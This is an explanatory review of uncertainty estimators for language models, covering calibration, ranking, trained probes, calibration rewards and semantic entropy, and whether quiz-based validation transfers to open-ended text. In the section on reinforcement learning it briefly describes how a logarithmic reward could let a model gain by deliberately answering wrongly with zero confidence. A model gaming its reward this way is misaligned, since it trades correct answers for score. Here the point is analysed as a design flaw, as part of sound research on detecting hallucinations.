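# Do uncertainty estimators validated on controlled tasks work on open-ended text?

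## What uncertainty estimators are and how they are tested

An uncertainty estimator is a procedure that gives a language model's answer a score meant to track how likely the answer is to be wrong. A system can use the score to decide whether to withhold the answer, look up more information, or refer the question to a person. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) defines an estimator as a function that takes a question and a response and returns one number, which is lower for more reliable responses. The definition is broad because researchers don't agree on what the number measures, and many methods are rules of thumb.

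Researchers mostly develop and test uncertainty estimators on short questions with a known answer, such as trivia or school arithmetic, then propose using them on summaries, explanations, biographies and other free text that has no answer key. How far the results carry over depends partly on the estimator and partly on which of its properties researchers measure.

### Why fluent text can be false

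A language model reads a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to a question x is therefore a product over its L tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

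The choice of token can be random, so the same question can produce different replies on different runs.

No step in this loop checks whether a statement is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why errors appear even when the training text contains none. A model learns spelling and grammar from patterns that recur millions of times, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can get the birthday wrong in a sentence that is as grammatical as a correct one. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that after training on next-token prediction alone, the rate of false statements about such facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely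 get a country's capital wrong, because the training text mentions it many times.

Developers remove many of these errors in later training, but most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each confidently gave a different invented expansion. A reader cannot tell such answers from correct ones by their style, so an estimator has to use some other signal.

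### Four families of estimator

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts uncertainty estimators into four families by where their signal comes from.

The uncertainty signal that takes the least computation is the model's token probabilities. One can compute P(y | x), the probability of reply y given prompt x, and treat improbable replies as suspect. This measure penalizes long replies. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token reply has probability 0.59 and a fifty-token reply 0.005, although the model is equally confident in each token. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability per token. The measure also depends on wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. The model nevertheless divides its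 probability between them. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the later training that makes a model follow instructions can also make its token probabilities match its accuracy less closely.

The second family of estimators measures disagreement between samples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. These different answers suggest that the model has no date to retrieve. Semantic entropy, the best-known estimator of this kind, groups answers with the same meaning and then measures the spread across groups. A cruder method draws two answers and abstains if they conflict. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 4,326 factual questions with four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude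 Opus 4.5. It reduced the number of wrong answers but also discarded some right ones. No method of this kind can detect an error that the model repeats every time.

Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted chat models for an answer and the probability that it was right. In another variant, they showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence. On trivia, science and common-misconception questions, the stated numbers usually matched accuracy better than the models' answer probabilities did, and often halved the measured calibration error. For this comparison, they had to estimate the chat models' answer probabilities from ten samples per question.

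A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between reading the text and choosing a token. A typical example is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023. They trained its classifier on the activations a model produced on true and false sentences about several topics. Probes require labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which companies selling a model as a service seldom give. Training on labelled examples makes probes work well on similar questions, but doesn't guarantee that they work on others.

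### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

To act on a score, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an answer. Recall is then the share of wrong answers that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

A reviewer can't tell from recall and the false-alarm rate alone what share of flagged answers will be wrong, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose an estimator with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 answers. If half are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, it flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones, and the share falls to 14%.

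Most papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Some papers use a related measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones. Its value is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

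Calibration is a separate property. An estimator is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an estimator is from this ideal. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

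The six answers below show how far ranking and calibration can come apart.

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence, method A | Confidence, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | 96% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 94% | 50% |
| 4 | no | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | no | 86% | 50% |
| 6 | no | 84% | 50% |

Method A ranks the answers perfectly. In all nine pairings of a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong answer has the lower confidence, so the AUROC is 1. But the method is badly calibrated. Answers above 90% confidence average 96% and are all correct, a gap of 4 points. Answers between 80% and 90% average 86% and are all wrong, a gap of 86 points. The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 45 points. Flagging every answer under 90% confidence catches all three errors with no false alarms, but a user who takes the percentages at face value and flags only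 answers under 50% catches none.

Method B, by contrast, always outputs 50%. Half the answers are right, so its ECE is zero. But identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses at random and always reports 50%.

Their data include a milder case. On science questions, they had ChatGPT choose a phrase such as "highly likely" and converted each phrase into the accuracy of the answers given with it on held-out questions. The ECE, which they compute by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, was 0.064 for the phrases and 0.256 for the sampled answer probabilities. But the phrases did worse, 0.674 against 0.752, on a measure that rewards ranking the answers most likely to be correct first.

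Bad calibration can often be repaired. Many estimators output raw scores on arbitrary scales, so *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) sorts graded answers into bins by raw score and reports the average quality in each bin as the confidence. Applied to method A, this would change every score above 90% to 100% and every score below 90% to zero, which would reduce the ECE to zero. But the repair requires graded answers, and it works only while scores relate to quality in new answers as they did in the graded ones. Bad ranking can't be repaired this way, because method B gives every answer the same 50%, and relabelling that score can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

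In the tables of the survey by Liang and colleagues, only two of the 35 entries for methods that compare sampled outputs by meaning list a calibration test, compared with 11 of the 18 entries for stated confidence and its variants. So for most disagreement-based methods, the literature shows how well they rank answers on some benchmark, but little about what any particular score means.

### Two reasons for a spread of answers

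A model may give different answers to the same question because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, when it has several right answers or the outcome depends on chance, and more training would not reduce it. "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert" has dozens of good answers, so a model that knows them all will vary from run to run. A model that is making up someone's birthday will also vary, so variation alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

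To warn of errors, an estimator needs to respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore the rest, but token probabilities and disagreement between samples both mix the two. The boundary between them also depends on what counts as a different answer, as Liang and colleagues note, since two phrasings of one fact are different strings with the same meaning. Vague questions are hard to classify because the variation in answers they should cause comes from the question itself, yet one request for clarification would remove it.

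### Controlled tasks and open-ended text

A task is controlled when researchers know the correct answer exactly, or know by construction how the correct answers should be distributed, as with the roll of a die. Arithmetic is the clearest example. A program can grade sums without error, so a failure in the results is due to the estimator, not the grader. The program can also generate as many new sums as the experiment needs, which matters because AUROC and ECE are noisy on small samples. The model cannot have memorised these new sums. Trivia benchmarks are only partly controlled. They have an answer key, but the number of questions is finite, and any that are on the public web may be in the training data.

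Controlled tasks also let an experimenter change one thing at a time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses 539 triplets of matched questions. In each triplet, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one is too vague to answer without clarification. Subject and format stay the same within a triplet, and the models' replies are of similar length, so a change in an estimator's performance is probably due to the kind of uncertainty.

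Open-ended text lacks most of these conveniences. Several answers may be right, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten good ones gives each only 10%, which would suggest ignorance on a single-answer quiz. One reply may also contain many claims. A paragraph on George Orwell can have the birthplace right and a publication date wrong, and a single score for the paragraph can't capture both. Researchers therefore split replies into claims and score each one, but Vashurin and colleagues observe that when a long text is sampled again, the new version may omit the claim in question, leaving nothing to compare.

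Answer length also varies, from a word to several pages, which affects any score that sums or averages over tokens. A person or another model must judge whether free text is correct, and their grading mistakes affect every metric above. The base rate of errors also changes with the questions. Kalai and colleagues cite an error rate above three quarters for OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, whereas errors are rare on questions about capital cities. A flag that is useful on the hard questions may be nearly worthless on the easy ones, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

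### Three senses of transfer

The statement that an estimator "transfers" to open-ended text can mean three things, which can hold or fail separately.

Saying that an estimator works on open-ended text can mean that it still ranks answers well, mostly giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. This is enough for a reviewer who has time to read only the 50 most uncertain replies out of 1,000.

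Working on open-ended text can mean that an estimator stays calibrated, so that 90% confidence still goes with 90% accuracy, or that a threshold chosen for 80% recall still achieves it. An automatic system that blocks or releases answers depends on this. Calibration and thresholds can fail even when the ranking stays perfect. If longer replies raise every uncertainty score by the same amount, the order of the answers does not change, but the old threshold flags far too many. Bakman and colleagues found that, for most of the 19 estimators they tested, the threshold was highly sensitive to differences between the questions used to set it and those in the test.

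Or it can mean that the order of the estimators holds, so that the method which wins on a benchmark also wins in use. Anyone who picks an estimator from a published comparison assumes as much. Kang and colleagues ran the same methods on trivia questions, on arithmetic word problems and on the factual claims in generated biographies. These are some of their AUROC values for Llama-3 8B, a small open model from 2024:

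| Estimator | Trivia | Arithmetic | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS (a trained scorer that reads token probabilities) | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement between samples) | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |

The probe ranked second of 16 methods on trivia and thirteenth of 15 on biographies. Stated confidence ranked ninth on trivia, thirteenth on arithmetic and first on biographies. Small differences decide the biography rankings, because all 15 scores fall between 0.636 and 0.698. The lead of stated confidence is still probably real, because it also came first on GPT-4o-mini, by a wider margin (0.717 against 0.681 for the runner-up). A firmer result is that the two methods trained on labelled answers led clearly on both short tasks but lost their whole advantage on the long one.

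Stated confidence can perform worse outside the quiz format. In *Why Don't You Know?*, it ranked second of 16 methods on questions with one right answer but last on questions with several, and its average prediction-rejection ratio over five models fell from 0.611 to 0.262. It stayed competitive with GPT-4.1 but dropped sharply with Llama-3.3-70B, so an estimator's ranking can depend on the model as much as on the task.

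## Models trained to predict their own accuracy on quiz questions

The stated-confidence scores reported so far came from prompting alone. Since 2022 researchers have also trained models to predict their own accuracy. They grade thousands of a model's answers, then train the model, or a small classifier attached to it, to predict the grades. This requires cheap, exact grading, so nearly all of the training uses arithmetic, trivia or multiple-choice exams. Whether the training helps on open-ended text depends on whether the model learns a general sign of error or only which kinds of quiz question it tends to get wrong.

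### Early tests on arithmetic and trivia

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, which they subdivided by number of digits and number format. They labeled each training answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that subdivision. If GPT-3 solved 19% of one type of problem, every answer to that type was labeled "19%", including the correct ones. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

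The roughly 10,000 training examples came from addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. The test problems were either multiplication and division or questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the questions with several answers, so a calibrated model's confidence had to be much higher on those questions than in training. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

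| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after training | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| One constant percentage for every answer | 31.1 | 8.5 |

The stated percentages adapted best to the questions with several right answers, though they were still too low. On multiplication and division, they did worse than a constant chosen to fit the training set. The constant did well there only because GPT-3's accuracy was within nine points of its accuracy in training. Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned that big numbers are hard. A simple statistical model given only the operator, the number of digits and the number format was less accurate on both test sets, though its squared error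 was only slightly higher on the questions with several answers. The subject and format of the questions barely changed between training and test, and Lin and colleagues called for tests on other subjects, such as history and biology, and on long-form answers.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. For each question in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, they sampled 30 answers from a 52-billion-parameter model and graded them. They then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model to predict, from the question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". P(IK) can be high even when the model is guessing, if a question has many right answers. For example, a model asked for a composite number up to 100 will be right about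 three times in four if it picks a number at random, so it will appear to know the answer.

The researchers tested the trivia-trained version on four different kinds of task and compared it with a version also trained on three of them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a method that always outputs 50% scores 0.25.

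| Task | AUROC, trivia training | Brier, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths word problems (never in training) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

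The trivia-trained version separated easy from hard questions even better on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse because its confidence no longer matched the model's accuracy. On the last-word task, it gave nearly every question low confidence and did much worse than assigning 50% to every question would have. Most errors outside trivia were due to underconfidence. But on the word problems, training on more tasks turned underconfidence into overconfidence, so a user could not fix the estimates by always adding a few points.

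Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They trained it on two 12-billion-parameter models with different training texts, then compared scores on trivia questions that only one model got right. Model A's score averaged 0.463 on questions only A got right and 0.408 on questions only B got right. Model B's score averaged 0.477 on questions only B got right and 0.409 on questions only A got right. These gaps of about six points suggest that most of the score reflects general difficulty. But the score also responds to information in the prompt. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

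### The same exam with and without options

Moving from trivia to Python changes subject, format and difficulty together. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) varied the format alone. They made a second version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by deleting the options, so the model had to write its own answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared each written answer with the reference answer. On a sample, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average.

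In one study, researchers trained several estimators on graded answers from six small LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. One was a probe on an unchanged model. Another was the model itself, fine-tuned through a small set of added weights to say accurately whether its answer was correct. The probe beat untrained methods on multiple choice, but a probe trained on multiple choice did not carry over to written answers. The fine-tuned estimator did carry over, and it even outperformed a probe trained directly on written answers. Moving from multiple choice to written answers was still harder than the reverse.

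This is good evidence that an estimator can work without answer options. It is weaker evidence about open-ended text more broadly, because each question still had one reference answer that the model's reply had to match. A further test used 62 easy programming problems, with no code in the training data. The AUROC was 19 to 23 points higher than with untrained prompting for all three models, while the ECE was much lower for one and slightly higher for the other two. The AUROC of 0.80 for one of the three, LLaMA-2 7B, is based on only two correct programs (3.2% of the problems).

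Two further experiments by Kapoor and colleagues help show what the estimators had learned. In the first, they replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong option but kept the grade of the original answer, so an estimator could learn only which questions the model tends to miss. This estimator did about as well as the probe and much worse than the estimator trained on the real answers. In the second, they trained one model to predict another's errors. Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B did itself. Much of what a probe picks up may therefore be information about the question, and little of it may be available only to the model that answers.

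### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to identify the learned signal directly. They attached a linear probe to each of ten open models and trained it, together with a small set of added weights, to predict the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question before the model answered. They defined accuracy as the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which they could measure exactly.

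The experiments used five datasets: a broad academic exam (MMLU-Pro) with four and with ten answer options, a medical exam (MedMCQA) with four, and generated arithmetic questions with four and with ten. In each dataset, no topic appeared in both training and test. The test topics were computer science, history and philosophy for the academic exam; ophthalmology, physiology and skin for the medical exam; and multiplication by a one-digit number for arithmetic.

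For every question they also computed output consistency, a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option. With M options and probabilities p₁ to p_M, it is

C = 1 − H / log M, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M)

H is the entropy of the distribution. C is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The formula takes no account of which option is right, as these invented cases with four options show:

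| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 97% | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 1% | 0.88 |

Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from written percentages and the other from a probe, but an untrained probe would be no better as a baseline because it outputs arbitrary numbers. Training improved the correlation for every model on every dataset.

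Yax and colleagues plotted individual questions and found a systematic failure that the average of 0.73 does not show. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical exam, the plot of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. Confidence was high where the model put nearly all its probability on the right option, lower where it split its probability between options, and high again on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions. The same confidence scores formed nearly a straight line when plotted against output consistency. Their correlation with consistency was 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

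The pattern reversed on arithmetic. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy, compared with 0.84 for consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected that this had to do with how close the test questions were to the training questions, since one-digit multiplication falls between one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, which were both in the training set. Philosophy questions have no such close matches among exam questions on law, physics and business.

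To test this, they ran every trained model on the held-out topics of all five datasets. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical exams | −0.14 |
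| Academic or medical exam | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic had thus learned to predict their accuracy only on arithmetic. On other subjects, their confidence tracked the consistency of their answers, as it did for models that had never trained on arithmetic.

The shift also appeared in individual questions. Yax and colleagues used a separate model to measure how far each of the 38,581 test questions was in meaning from its 100 nearest neighbours in each training set. As this distance increased, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

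Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, on both training and test questions. With more training on the academic and medical exams, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the held-out topics it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a related loss in models fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. Calibration on validation questions was best early in training, then worsened while accuracy barely improved.

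Yax and colleagues also retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network, because the model computes its option probabilities from the last layer, and a probe there may just copy their concentration. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On the academic and medical exams, confidence still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, by as much as before, but the close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. So the consistency signal is present well before the output, while information about local accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

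### Why confident errors escape

Consistency transfers because it is a property of the model's own computation, which occurs for every question on any subject. Accuracy also depends on which option is right, a fact outside the model. The model can learn that fact only from graded examples, and grades in pharmacology are little help in predicting its accuracy in ophthalmology. Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge and accuracy to third-person knowledge. An outside observer could learn from past results that a model is weak at three-digit multiplication, but would need new results to judge it on history questions.

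The training objective explains the pattern of errors. The probe is trained to minimise the squared gap between its output and the model's accuracy. Suppose that on each of 100 unfamiliar questions the model puts 97% of its probability on one option, which is right 70 times, and that in the other 30 cases it gives the right option 1%. If nothing in the activations separates the 70 from the 30, the probe minimises its squared error by outputting their average accuracy, 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 68%, for all 100. That output is calibrated for the group but can't distinguish the 30 errors, because it is the same for every question. On questions where the model spreads its probability evenly, the best output is the accuracy of a random guess, which explains why confidence for Qwen3.5-9B stopped at 25%.

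A trained estimator is still useful on unfamiliar subjects, since models are wrong more often when their answers are inconsistent. On the medical exam, the estimator's predictions for Qwen3.5-9B still had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. But like methods based on repeated sampling, such as semantic entropy, a trained estimator can miss falsehoods that a model absorbed from its training text, because the model may repeat them as consistently as truths. Combining a trained estimator with a sampling method may therefore add less protection than two independent checks would. A second model that makes different errors is a more promising check, because Mistral could predict LLaMA-2's mistakes, though Kapoor and colleagues did not test it separately on confident errors.

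Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to current systems. The ten models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each. They answered without writing out any reasoning, and their average accuracy on the held-out academic questions with four options was 51.5%. A more capable model's favoured option is right more often, so its consistency should predict accuracy better, but it is not known whether its remaining errors would be mostly confident ones. All the questions were multiple choice, and the exact consistency scores relied on a fixed list of options, which free text does not have.

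### Learning from a weakened model

If a model answers nearly every available training question correctly, a probe trained on its answers has almost no errors to learn from and learns to output high confidence everywhere. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that model accuracy even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions designed to stay difficult, rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. They modify a copy of the model so that it fails on easy questions, train a probe on the copy, and apply the probe to the original.

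They weakened the copy using either dropout or unlearning. Dropout switches off random parts of the network's attention layers, which adds noise. Unlearning runs training in reverse on a set of easy science questions, so the copy becomes less likely to give the answers it used to give. The damage has to be mild because a probe trained on a badly altered copy would not fit the original's activations. They chose the amount of damage without using any hard questions, by picking the setting at which the probe's outputs on easy questions varied most.

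The probe was trained on 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions, on which the three tested models scored over 90%. The hard tests were 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and the science part of MMLU-Pro. These are the results for dropout with a probe that reads the activations after the model has answered. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for an ordinary probe trained on the undamaged model.

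| Test and model | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.494 → 0.227 | 0.685 → 0.624 | 0.551 → 0.179 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 14B | 0.396 → 0.292 | 0.591 → 0.574 | 0.399 → 0.237 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3 12B | 0.598 → 0.531 | 0.486 → 0.529 | 0.610 → 0.533 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.423 → 0.219 | 0.741 → 0.708 | 0.455 → 0.100 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 14B | 0.265 → 0.206 | 0.683 → 0.655 | 0.261 → 0.086 |
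| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 12B | 0.387 → 0.301 | 0.732 → 0.694 | 0.406 → 0.274 |

Across all 12 comparisons, including those with probes that read the activations before the answer, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and unlearning in 10. Nearly all of the gain came from better calibration. Dropout lowered the AUROC in 6 comparisons and unlearning in 8, so the new probes were mostly no better, and often worse, at picking out the wrong answers. Hager and colleagues compare the method to recalibration after the fact, with the advantage that it needs no hard questions.

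The ordinary probes were so overconfident on these tests that they were easy to beat. Always outputting 50% needs no training and gives a Brier score of 0.25, and three of the six dropout probes in the table did worse than that. Dropout also worsened calibration more than unlearning did on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Phi-4 answered 97.9% of these questions correctly, but dropout raised its probe's ECE from 0.008 to 0.181.

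Hager and colleagues published four months before Yax and colleagues reported the finding about confident errors, and their results give little reason to think that their method solves that problem. Weakening a model can give a probe examples of uncertainty, which reduces overconfidence on hard questions. But separating confident errors from confident correct answers would require better ranking, and ranking did not improve. Both groups used only multiple-choice questions in these tests.

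### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Recent work has moved from separate probes back to stated confidence, which a model can attach to any text. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and used the reward

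R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

Not every scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence also encourages correct answers. If the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared, a model can do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but avoids this problem by training only the model's confidence in an answer it has already given.

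*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the squared penalty from a choice between answering and abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, where t is the user's threshold for an acceptable answer. A model with confidence p answers whenever p exceeds t. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, its reward is 2pc − p², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This equals c − (p − c)², so the reward that trains a model to state its confidence also trains it for users who want different levels of caution.

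Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
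|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, then a linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward gave the best ECE on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the AUROC hardly changed. However, the model's percentages were about 3 points off on HotpotQA and 21 points off on the other sets, so validating it only on HotpotQA would have greatly understated its error elsewhere. The linear probe had an ECE of only 0.10 on HotpotQA, but it could barely rank correct answers above wrong ones even there. The newer *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, and still computes the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one. All of Damani and colleagues' tests also used answers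 short enough to check against a key.

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to long text. Its models write a passage about a person, place or product and add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, a language model checks each sentence against web search results, and the reward increases as the score gets closer to the verdict. The training topics came from real conversations between users and chatbots. The tests included biographies and a separate collection of entities such as cities, films and companies.

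On the biographies, scores from Llama-3 8B trained with one version of the method had a rank correlation of 0.67 with factual accuracy, compared with 0.64 for LUQ, an estimator that measures disagreement between sampled passages. Expected calibration error, adapted to allow for partly correct sentences, was 6.1% for the trained model and 29.5% for LUQ. Scores from prompting without training had a rank correlation of only 0.11. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce useful confidence scores for individual sentences in free text, at least for encyclopaedic descriptions that a checker can compare with sources.

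The same models gave competitive confidence scores on TriviaQA, so the training carried over from long passages to short questions. Oversight of open-ended text requires transfer in the other direction, from quizzes to long passages. Neither experiment measures this, because Damani and colleagues trained and tested on short answers, and Zhang and colleagues trained on long text. Success in one direction is weak evidence of success in the other, since Kapoor and colleagues found that even within a single exam, transfer from multiple choice to written answers was harder than the reverse.

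## Disagreement between sampled answers when several answers are right

Sampling methods directly measure how consistent a model's answers are, which is mostly what trained probes track on unfamiliar subjects. They need no graded examples, but when a question has several right answers, they can treat variation among those answers as a sign of ignorance.

Several groups have tested semantic entropy on questions with more than one right answer. Their results range from no loss of ranking ability to near-random performance. Much of the difference comes from how each group defines a good answer.

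### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy so that differences in wording would not count as uncertainty. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times and keep every answer. Fewer than 20 samples are often enough.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller language model reads each pair of answers together with the question and judges whether each answer implies the other. If both implications hold, the two answers belong in one group.
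3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then compute the entropy over the groups.

If p(c) is the total probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

with natural logarithms. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. After grouping, "Paris" has 0.9 and "London" has 0.1, so the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", grouping would have changed nothing, and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

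Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, using the open OPT models. It predicted which answers were right better than ordinary entropy or asking the model whether its answer was true. Its advantage grew with model size. They checked the grouping step by hand on 300 outputs and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

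The validation used question answering partly because right answers are easier to establish there than in tasks such as summarization. These questions normally have one right answer, so the validation did not show how the method behaves when there are several.

### Why it works with one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, set out to explain why sampling methods succeed on such benchmarks. They compare two distributions over answers, grouped by meaning. The model's distribution is p, and the true distribution p\* gives the probability that each answer should have. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

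CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

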